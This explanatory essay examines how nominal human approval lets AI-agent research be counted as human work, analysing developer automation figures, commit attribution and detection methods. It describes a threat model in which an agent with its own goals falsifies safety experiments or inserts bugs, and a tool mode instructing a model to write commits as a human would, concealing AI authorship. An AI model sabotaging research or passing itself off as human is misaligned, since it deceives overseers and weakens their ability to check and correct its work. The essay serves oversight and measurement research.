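# Nominal human review and the classification of AI-generated research as human work

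## Producing, reviewing and approving AI research work

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code or running experiments, with little or no instruction in between. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that agents carry out. To produce these figures, a company must decide whether to count work that an agent produced and a person then approved as the agent's, the person's or something in between. That decision can change the totals a great deal.

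Much of this research ends up as code, but writing code is only one part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents, follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agent use grew in all six phases between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

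### From a request to a merged change

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn better if its training data came in a different order. She types a paragraph asking an agent to try this on a small model, compare it with the current method, and add it to the team's training code if it helps. The agent reads the existing code, implements the new order, writes a script that trains two small models, and starts both runs. When one crashes, the agent finds the bug, fixes it and starts again. Some hours later, it has two sets of results and writes a summary with a chart, concluding that the new order helped.

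As it works, the agent saves its changes in commits. A commit is a recorded change to code, with an author's name and a message. If the agent runs on the researcher's machine under her account, the name may well be hers. The agent then opens a pull request, which submits one or more commits for review before they enter the shared code. Colleagues or other agents can comment on it and ask for changes. A person then approves it by pressing a button, which records that the person accepted the work but does not show that they read or understood it. The pull request is then merged, meaning its changes join the shared code, and the next training run uses them.

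A real pipeline can run with even less human involvement. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built an internal software product over five months without writing any code by hand. The work was not research, but the path to a merge is the same. An engineer describes a task, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes the code, opens the pull request, reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they have no more objections. Human review is optional, and agents often do the merging. The team handled roughly 1,500 pull requests this way, about 3.5 per engineer per day, and single runs sometimes lasted more than six hours while the engineers slept.

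Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its model Claude to develop new models, gives the clearest example from research itself. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, though their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. It would be odd to call this human research with AI help, even if a person approved every line.

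In most cases, it is less clear whether human review was nominal. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This may reflect substantial human involvement, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that an intervention rate does not distinguish a person who understood the code and corrected it from one who saw a failure and had the agent try again.

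### Producer, reviewer and approver

The producer is the person or AI system that did the work, regardless of who approved it or whose name is on it. In the invented case, the agent produced the code, the experiment and the summary. The researcher supplied the idea, which a careful record would credit separately. The reviewer is whoever examined the work, and the approver is whoever accepted it. Among human programmers, one person typically wrote the code and a colleague both reviewed and approved it, so two names were enough to record all three roles. When an agent produces the work, the researcher's name may be on commits she never read, her colleague may be the approver, and a second agent may have done the only close reading.

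Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much AI performed. This is a sensible rule about responsibility, but it does not determine who produced the work, because a person can be fully accountable for an experiment that an agent designed and ran.

Suppose the colleague opens the pull request, sees that the automated tests passed, skims the agent's summary and approves, all in ninety seconds. This is nominal review, meaning approval with too little examination to have found a serious fault or changed the result. Suppose instead that he spends an afternoon on it. He checks that both models saw the same data, repeats the comparison with a different random seed, finds that the improvement holds, and approves. This is substantive review, meaning examination by someone with the competence, time and authority to find faults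 and to change or reject the work. Both reviews leave the same entry in the record, consisting of his name, a time and an approval.

The definition of substantive review requires the reviewer to have all of competence, time and authority. An expert with two hundred pull requests waiting lacks the time, and a new employee who cannot delay a launch lacks the authority. The reviewer does not have to find any problems, since good work can pass a hard examination unchanged.

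How much review a change needs depends on what could be wrong with it. Lopopolo's team has agents that regularly submit small clean-up changes to the code, most of which a reviewer can get through in under a minute. A minute may be enough to check a renamed function, but it is almost certainly too little for a change to how a model trains. Some teams divide their reviewing this way. The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still reviewed critical changes manually and left more of the product's "outer layers" to automated review. That seems a reasonable use of scarce attention, but some of the merged code may have had no human review, and a figure for human-reviewed work should exclude that code.

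Even a thorough review does not make the reviewer the producer. The colleague who spent his afternoon on the pull request can vouch for the experiment, but the agent still designed it. If he throws out the comparison and designs a better one, part of the work is now his, though there is no sharp line between correcting work and producing it.

The record can therefore mislead in three ways. Agent work that a person approves without examining appears to have been checked. Work that an agent commits under a human name appears to be human-written. And when people approve agent work in small pieces, it appears closely supervised, although nobody may have examined the whole. For example, a new training method might arrive as forty harmless pull requests, all approved, without anyone having asked whether the method works as the agent described. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues count contributions,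 where a contribution is a unit of research defined by its purpose and effect, however many commits or agent runs it took. All three problems can affect the same piece of work, as when every commit in those forty pull requests carries the researcher's name and each request is approved quickly.

### Why the classification matters

Scientists have proposed human approval as a safety condition, but its strength depends on the quality of the approvals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed limits that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China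 Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. One limit ruled out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit also covers creating new systems at least as capable as the old one, which agents at an AI company help to do.

The wording requires both approval and assistance, but the signatories defined neither. On a strict reading, a person who only presses a button has approved without assisting, so the system has crossed the line. A loose reading counts the original request as assistance and the button press as approval, so nearly any pipeline with a person at each end complies, even if nobody knows what changed. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who must show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A developer that relies on its approvals to show this would have to show what those approvals consisted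 of.

A year later the gap was still open. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, restated the red line and wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. It does not supply the missing criteria. What it offers is a standard of understanding: by the time agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering, the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems and establishes that they are safe. (The threshold has an unusually concrete definition. A company has reached it when giving up its agents would cost more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers.)

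One of the dangers Clymer and colleagues considered is sabotage. An agent with its own goals might falsify the results of a safety experiment or insert bugs into the code that runs it. Substantive review has some chance of catching this, while nominal review has almost none, so a company that cannot tell them apart does not know how well it is protected. The paper also recommends that developers track how much code agents generate autonomously, as one of several signs that they need stronger safeguards. A company that counts agent code as human code will underestimate this amount and may strengthen its safeguards too late.

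Bodkin and colleagues go further, and call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They argue that a company can honour the IDAIS red line only if people there understand the work and answer for it. "Meaningless" is slightly too strong, because even an uninformed approval makes somebody answerable, and a person who can approve can also refuse. But such an approval is very weak evidence that a human examined the work, and there are signs that examination is getting rarer. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

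*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the existing evidence insufficient for measuring how far AI research has been automated and called for better access to indicators. Developers' own figures are among the few indicators outsiders can see, so a government or researcher trying to work out how fast the human role is shrinking has to trust how developers classify work as human or AI.

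### Deliberate relabelling and ordinary habit

Deliberate relabelling means knowingly recording an agent's work as human work so that others will believe a human did it. Ordinary habits can inflate the total of work recorded as human in the same way, without any intent to deceive. A programmer may leave the author setting on their computer unchanged, a researcher with a deadline may approve whatever passes the tests, and a team may break a large change into small pull requests, which has long been good practice because small changes are easier to read. The pressure towards such habits grows with the volume of agent work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the easiest way to relieve that bottleneck is to review less. Motive matters in judging whether a company lied, but classifying a piece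 of work requires knowing only who produced it and how far a person examined it.

As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a frontier developer deliberately relabelling AI-produced research as human work to change its reported figures. This is only weak reassurance, because the records that would reveal such a case are mostly internal. Not all incentives favour hiding AI's share of the work, however. Anthropic openly reports that Claude writes most of its code, and a company that sells coding agents can benefit from reporting a high figure.

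The nearest thing to a documented case concerns public software. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. Kim (2026), an independent developer who examined the code, described an "undercover mode" that applies when Anthropic's employees use the tool in code repositories other than the company's internal ones. Its instructions bar the model from mentioning internal codenames, internal projects or the phrase "Claude Code". Employees can force the mode on but not off. Kim noted that their AI-written commits to open-source projects therefore carry no sign that an AI wrote them. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* also reported that the feature made such code look entirely human-written. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

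Someone at Anthropic built this feature deliberately. According to a comment in the code, its purpose is to prevent leaks of model codenames. The education company DeepLearning.AI similarly suggested in *Inside Claude Code* that the feature may let Anthropic test unannounced models in public without revealing them. Kim objected that hiding codenames is different from having an AI pretend to be human. Confidentiality seems to explain why the company would hide which model wrote a commit, but not why it would also hide that an AI wrote it.

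The mode will probably lead outsiders who estimate AI's share of open-source work from traces in commits to count some of Anthropic's AI-written code as human. The leak does not show how many public commits the mode affected. None of this shows that Anthropic altered its research figures, because those describe code merged into its own codebase and the mode is meant for outside repositories.

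## How published measures count work that a person approved

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes into its training code in a month, and a person approves every one. AI agents made 120 with no human input between the request and the approval. They made another 500 while a person steered them, for instance by correcting a plan or sending back a bad result. People made 300 with AI help and 80 on their own. AI's share of this work depends on the counting rule.

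| Rule for calling a change AI work | Changes | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made it and no person approved it | 0 | 0% |
| An agent made it and no person steered it | 120 | 12% |
| An agent produced the text | 620 | 62% |
| AI helped in any way | 920 | 92% |

The company could publish any of these numbers from the same records. The 0% is close to worthless, since it would stay at 0% even if agents made all 1,000 changes and a person just clicked to approve each one. The 62% is the best measure of who produced the code, though it counts a change as entirely an agent's work even if a person supplied the design. The 12% is the most useful for judging how much work goes through without human influence, but it depends heavily on how the company defines steering. If typing "carry on" halfway through a run counts, 100 of the 120 changes might move to the steered group, and the share would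 fall to 2%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published figures of this general kind. Their rules differ, and it takes some work to find out which rule each figure uses.

### Where "leads" ends and "autonomous" begins

Anthropic's figure uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks for computer researchers are too broad to track AI research, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks. Its staff then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI automates it.

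| Level | Name | Epoch AI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" |
| 1 | Marginal | "occasionally convenient" for things like lookups and brainstorming, with no change in how people do the work or who does it |
| 2 | Assists | "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task", while the "human mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction", and the "human still makes calls and stitches things together" |
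| 4 | Leads | AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", and the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | Autonomous | "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

The scale describes reasonably well how the human role changes as agents take on more, from reviewing everything at level 2 to approving outputs by level 4. But it does not distinguish an approval given after an afternoon of checking from one given with no checking at all.

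The gap matters most at the top of the scale, between levels 4 and 5. At both levels the AI does the task more or less from end to end. A task clearly belongs at level 4 if a person supervises, course-corrects and approves the work. If the person only approves it, after ninety seconds, the task also fits level 5, which allows a little human involvement. The 120 unsteered changes in the example could therefore go to either level. Level 5 seems the better fit if the approvals were nominal, because they then had almost no chance of changing the result. A rater who assigns level 4 to anything a person approved would put all 120 there, and the company could then report that none of its work was autonomous.

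The scale also mixes what an AI can do with what a company lets it do. If a company requires human approval before every merge, a rater of this kind will never rate its coding work level 5, however capable the agents become. If the company then dropped the requirement, the same agents would immediately reach level 5. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and describes it as a system that can work under human supervision. By Epoch AI's wording, even that system would lead its research tasks without being autonomous, so the label could still apply in 2028.

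Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and presents the list as a first attempt, so this is at most a minor criticism of it. It designed the scale to show how far AI has come on different types of task. The exact boundaries matter more in a published figure for a company's actual work.

### Anthropic's rating of its own research

Anthropic published such a figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and said it would publish the measures regularly.

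*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge model assigned the automation levels.

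As of August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. More than 64% was therefore at level 3 ("collaborates"), where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. Because level 3 is one step below "leads", a somewhat more generous judge could have produced a figure much higher than 26%.

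The index gives each piece of work a single level, which combines how much the AI did with what the person did. Suppose Claude designs and runs two experiments from one-line requests. One researcher repeats the key comparison before approving the first experiment, and another approves the second from the summary. Both experiments can reasonably receive a 4, so the level doesn't show how many of the approvals behind the 26% resemble the second researcher's.

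The count also depends on how the judge interpreted level 5. IT之家 explains level 5 as work that needs no human intervention and level 4 as work that people only supervise. If the judge read the levels that way, one approval would keep a task out of level 5. Under Epoch AI's looser wording, a nominally approved task could count as autonomous. The autonomous share of Anthropic's research could then be anything from 0% to 26%. The upper end would require every approval in that group to be nominal, which is very unlikely, but the index alone does not narrow the range.

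A rating for a whole category could hide autonomous work in another way. If agents ran a third of the tasks in some category with no human involvement, and people steered the rest, a judge who rated the category as a whole could fairly give it a 4. The autonomous third would then disappear from the total. (The same goes for dividing a large task into smaller ones, each with its own approval.)

Claude may be biased when it rates its own part in the work. A human judge with the same documents would also have trouble telling whether an approver had read the work carefully, because a company's records include the approval but often contain no evidence of careful reading.

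Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. They cover what agents did on Anthropic's systems, not whether anyone checked that an agent's experiment supported its conclusion, though a reader could easily confuse the two. An automatic monitor checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second monitor looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time for catching dangerous behaviour, since the monitors are there to find the worst cases, but a transcript can pass both monitors with a badly flawed experiment in it.

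Anthropic calls the measures prototypes and acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such metrics, and to give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### What METR could confirm

In November, the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier AI models, followed with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

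METR mainly asked how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is easier to separate from approvals. It concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Nominal approval cannot distort a measure of speed in the way it distorts a count of human work, because the models would have improved just as much if agents did most of the research and people approved it with little review.

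METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the acceleration, not of the research, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 26%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI could cause that much of the speed-up whether it led a quarter of the tasks or half of them.

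Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet produce major advances in the central parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life" that could mean this will soon change. This finding only partly supports Anthropic's claim that no work was fully autonomous, because it does not rule out autonomous work that is less significant or that concerns less important parts of training. Nominal approval is probably most common for such work, since people tend to save their attention for the changes that matter most.

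Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. The kinds of evidence METR said it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. None of these concerns how closely people examine agents' work, so there is no particular reason to think the redactions hide information about approvals, though they do make METR's estimate of the speed-up harder to check.

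A planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety did not take place either, because Anthropic dropped it midway. The company had published its own figures for this split in September, alongside the automation index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress should want to see the full version. That seems right for learning about the speed of progress, but Congress would also have to ask for the review records to learn about approvals.

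The assessment did expose one case in which a published category hid how close a figure was to the category's boundary. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, though it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own estimate supported. "None fully autonomous" may have the same weakness if much of the work rated "leads" is close to fully autonomous.

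METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took a similar view of another boundary, Anthropic's early warning threshold. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders with access to the evidence can at least argue about where such a threshold lies, but most people have no such access. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) points out that AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks.

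### Counting hours and interventions

OpenAI's best-known figure, from September 2026, compares the hours agents ran with the hours people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI did not publish a share of work at each level.

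The 3.1 figure is the number of hours agents run for each hour a person works. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it includes agents started by other agents, and that several can run at once. It comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, or about 76% of all hours. Reporting this as 76% of the research would be a mistake, because an agent that spends a night retrying a crashed run adds as many hours as one that finds a better training method. A faster model could also lower the figure by doing the same work in fewer hours.

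The figure is still useful here because approving an agent's work does not turn the agent's hours into human hours. It also gives a rough upper limit on the attention people can give that work. If everyone in the research organisation did nothing but review agents' work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent ran. In practice they have much less, since they also plan, meet and write. Some agent-hours need no review, such as those spent waiting for a training run to finish, so a low ratio does not prove that reviews are nominal. It does mean that people cannot read everything closely. The number of researchers who run four or more agents at once is also rising, which divides their attention further.

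OpenAI also reports the intervention rate mentioned earlier, which was over half for successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated these times and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis covers six months and includes only tasks for which the classifier could establish an outcome. OpenAI takes the rate as evidence that agents still need significant human steering.

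That is a reasonable reading, and the figure is more informative than a count of approvals because it measures what people did during the work. But OpenAI's notes on its methods do not define an intervention, so Bodkin and colleagues' objection to such rates fully applies. An intervention could even include answering an agent's request for permission. In the example of 1,000 changes, a broad definition would group many of the 120 unsteered changes with the 500.

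The rate can also understate human involvement. A researcher might leave an agent alone for six hours and then spend a day examining its results. If the classifier counted only interventions during the task, it would miss this substantive review. Because the rate covers only successful tasks, it also excludes those that failed because nobody was watching the agent. It is therefore a poor guide to how often people supervise agents in general.

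The figure also means that some of these tasks, but less than half, succeeded without intervention. OpenAI says its systems now amount to an automated "research intern", which it defines as one that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. For the tasks without intervention, that direction may have been only the original request. Whether these tasks belong at level 4 or level 5 then depends on what a person did with the result, which neither of OpenAI's figures measures.

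### Google's two percentages

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In its safety and security report for the model Gemini 4 Argon, Google said that autonomous agents made 11.9% of pull requests. That leaves 88.1%, so the 88% is very probably just the remainder rather than a direct measurement of human involvement.

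If the 88% is a remainder, Google could have calculated it without observing any steering. It would have identified the pull requests that came from autonomous agents and described all the others as changes that a person steered or contributed to. That description is true of code that an engineer typed, but it is an assumption about code that an agent wrote in a session that an engineer started, because the engineer may have done nothing after the first request except approve the result. The accuracy of the 88% then depends on how well Google can recognise an autonomous agent. If Google goes by the account that opened the pull request, it would count the work of an agent using an engineer's account as work that a person steered or contributed to.

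Google seems to apply the opposite rule in its other figure, saying that 75% of its new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers. It credits AI with producing the code and reports the approval separately, which is better practice than letting the approval determine whether the code counts as human work. However, "approved by engineers" still covers every depth of review, from a glance at the test results to a full repetition of the work.

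The two percentages use different units, code in one case and changes in the other, and both could be true of the 1,000 changes in the example. A person steered or contributed to 880 of them, or 88%. If all the changes are the same length, and AI wrote about 43% of the text in the 300 changes that people made with its help, then AI generated 75% of the code, including the 620 changes that agents made.

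A company that publishes only one of these numbers can also miss a large change in how it works. Suppose that a year later agents still make 620 of the 1,000 changes, but people have become busier and more trusting, so they steer only 100 and approve the other 520 without looking closely. Agents still produce 62% of the changes, and AI still generates 75% of the code. Every change still has a human approval, so the AI share under that rule is still 0%. Only the share of unsteered agent work has changed, from 12% to 52%, and the company could calculate that share only if it had recorded steering directly or could at least tell which changes came from unsteered agents.

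## Finding out who produced work committed under a human name

A company can't rely on the names on its commits to find out how many of its changes came from agents. Git, the program most software teams use to keep the history of their code, requires an author for every commit, but it takes the name from a setting and doesn't check who wrote the code.

### What a commit records

A commit can carry four kinds of information about who was involved.

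| Entry | Purpose | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Credits whoever wrote the change | Git's settings, or any name that the person or tool making the commit supplies |
| Committer | Names whoever added the commit to the history, such as a colleague who applied someone else's patch | Git's settings |
| Co-author line | Credits a further contributor | A line of text in the message, which a person or tool can add, change or leave out |
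| Sign-off line | In projects that use it, certifies that the named person may submit the code under the project's licence | Another line of text in the message |

When an agent commits under a researcher's Git settings, her name can appear as both author and committer. The programmer Tietze (2026) explains in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* how to make Codex commit under its own name instead, so that a team can later tell which commits Codex made. This is good practice, but the setting accepts any name.

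Some teams also sign commits cryptographically. A valid signature shows that whoever made the commit had access to a particular key, which makes it harder for a stranger to impersonate the researcher. It is much less useful for telling her work from her agent's, because an agent on her computer may be able to use her key.

### How the AI's part disappears

Information about who wrote a piece of code is usually lost without anyone trying to hide it. If a researcher asks a chatbot for a function, pastes it into a file and commits it, Git stores the same information as if she had typed it. The same is true of code suggestions she accepts in her editor, and of changes an agent makes on her computer that she then commits herself.

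Coding tools also differ in whether they credit themselves by default. Claude Code adds a co-author line naming Claude, according to an unofficial copy of its settings in brewpirate's *Attribution & Output*, though a user can turn this off by leaving the setting blank. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* says that Codex adds its co-author line only if the user has switched on a particular feature, and that a blank setting removes the line even then. This fits what a user on OpenAI's forum noticed. In *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, the user asked why Codex commits seemed to carry no marker when those from Claude, Devin and Copilot did. Counting co-author lines may therefore show much more AI work at a company that uses Claude Code than at one that uses Codex, even if both use agents equally.

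Anthropic's undercover mode is the clearest reported case of a tool designed to omit attribution. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that the mode leaves out AI co-author lines and calls for commit messages written "as a human developer would". Such messages would also make the commits harder to identify as AI-generated from their style.

Merging can remove any remaining markers. A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit, often with a new message. This keeps the main history short, but the new commit may omit the original authors and co-author lines. OpenAI squash-merges pull requests in the public Codex repository, so each of the 7,524 that Epoch AI studied appeared in the main history as a single commit. Epoch AI recovered the original commits' authors and dates from GitHub, which hosts the code. An investigator should therefore check the pull request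 before concluding that the evidence is gone.

Markers can also appear on work done without AI. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding a co-author line for Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, even for some people who had turned the AI features off. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reported that a principal engineer had approved the change without any description and that it was merged immediately. TechRadar (2026) reported that Microsoft reversed the default in version 1.119 after complaints. A co-author line is reasonable evidence that someone used AI, but it can be wrong, and it never shows how much of the work the AI did.

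### Three layers of detection

Bodkin and colleagues faced most of these problems when they measured AI use in 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI. They looked for traces of it in three layers.

The first is a marker in the commits, such as Claude's co-author address or the footer that Claude Code adds. They searched the first 12 commits of each pull request for these markers. The second is the account that opened the pull request, since some agents, including Devin and Copilot's coding agent, have their own accounts. The third is the name of the branch, the separate line of work where someone prepares a change before merging it. Some tools start branch names with a standard prefix, such as "codex/".

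Branch names are the weakest of the three signals because a person can choose the same prefix as an agent. To find out how often identification by branch name was correct, Bodkin and colleagues sampled pull requests identified only that way and looked for positive evidence that an agent had been involved.

| Branch prefix | Share with confirmed agent origin |
|---|---|
| copilot/ | 98% |
| codex/ | 95% |
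| cursor/ | 49% |
| claude/ | 42% |

The origin of the other half of the Cursor and Claude matches is unknown, so the low figures do not mean that people wrote them. A developer may have typed "claude/" herself, or an agent may have started the branch before she continued it on her own computer, and the two cases look identical. Bodkin and colleagues excluded one group of clear errors, branches whose commits all came from GitHub's own automation account. These branches had made up 18.4% of the sampled "claude/" matches.

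The uncertainty hardly affects the total, because few pull requests were identified by a weak branch name alone. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 16.83% of pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026 when they counted the weak matches, and in 16.72% when they required confirmation. The share had been 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 and 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that growth may come from tools marking their work more often, but a fivefold rise in six months very probably also reflects much more use of the tools.

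### Why 17% is a floor

The methods miss local work without markers, most Codex work done from the command line, and anything whose markers disappeared in a squash merge. They detected no AI at all in the study's baseline period, the first quarter of 2024, although programmers were already using chatbots and code suggestions.

There is another sign of undetected use in the output of 337 regular contributors. Among the 202 with detected AI use, the median amount of code submitted per quarter was about three times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Among the 135 without any detected use, it was still 2.3 times as high. Some of them may simply have worked more, or committed more files that ordinary programs generate. But it would be surprising if none of that increase came from AI. (The same study also measured how often people reviewed and commented on these changes, which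 bears on the depth of review rather than on who produced the work.)

The 17% is a floor only for the repositories in the study. Bodkin and colleagues left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, because squash merges or internal tools might have hidden it. If some of those organisations really used little AI, the share across all organisations could be lower than 17%. The floor also depends on false markers being rare, and they checked the first two layers by hand but did not sample them for false positives. The VS Code error probably did not inflate the figure, because they did not search for Copilot's co-author line.

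More importantly for classification, at least 17% of the pull requests involved AI, but agents may have produced a smaller share. A pull request counts if one of its first 12 commits has a marker, even if the agent only fixed a typing error and a person wrote everything else. The figure also does not apply to private code at frontier companies, where outsiders cannot see the traces and, as Bodkin and colleagues note, the incentives to show or hide AI use differ.

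### Rules on attribution and sign-off

A project can reduce the guesswork by requiring contributors to disclose AI use. The Linux kernel adopted such a policy with version 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces it to a 2025 meeting where the kernel's maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. They did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Sasha Levin, a developer who had pushed for the agreement, promised to write the policy down but not to enforce it.

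The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document separates accountability from disclosure. AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, the project's statement about the right to submit code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, add the sign-off and take full responsibility. If AI helped, the patch should also carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version.

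This is a sound division, but neither line identifies who or what wrote the code. The certificate has always let people sign off code that others wrote, if they have the right to pass it on. "Assisted-by" looks the same whether a model suggested one line or an agent wrote the whole patch. By signing off, the submitter also affirms that they reviewed the code, but the sign-off doesn't record how they reviewed it.

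The disclosure line may also be shortened or removed. In the July patch *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Jonathan Corbet, who circulated the patch, noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines before applying patches, and asked whether the change would persuade them to stop. The shorter line would be enough to count AI-assisted patches, but it would omit the agent's name, which an investigator could use to look for the right session record.

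### Inferring the producer from the code itself

When the markers are missing, a researcher can try to recognise AI-written code by its style. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to do this for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. They started with about 4,000 functions that people had written, many of them from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the human and AI versions apart. To avoid judging small edits, they applied it only to functions in which a commit had changed over 80% of the lines.

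In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier to 5 million functions and estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new or heavily changed Python functions from US developers by the end of 2024. On test data, it had an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it scored a random AI function higher than a random human one about 96% of the time. They also reported that it correctly flagged 95% of AI functions on average. Accuracy was somewhat lower on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI, though retraining on the newer models' code helped.

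These results are good enough for estimating totals because one can correct for known errors. Daniotti and colleagues used this formula:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 350 of 1,000 functions. If it catches 95% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones (a rate chosen for illustration), the corrected AI share is (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10), or about 29%. That total is right, but about 71 of the 350 flagged functions are human work, so a manager who used the flags to classify individual commits would be wrong about one flagged function in five.

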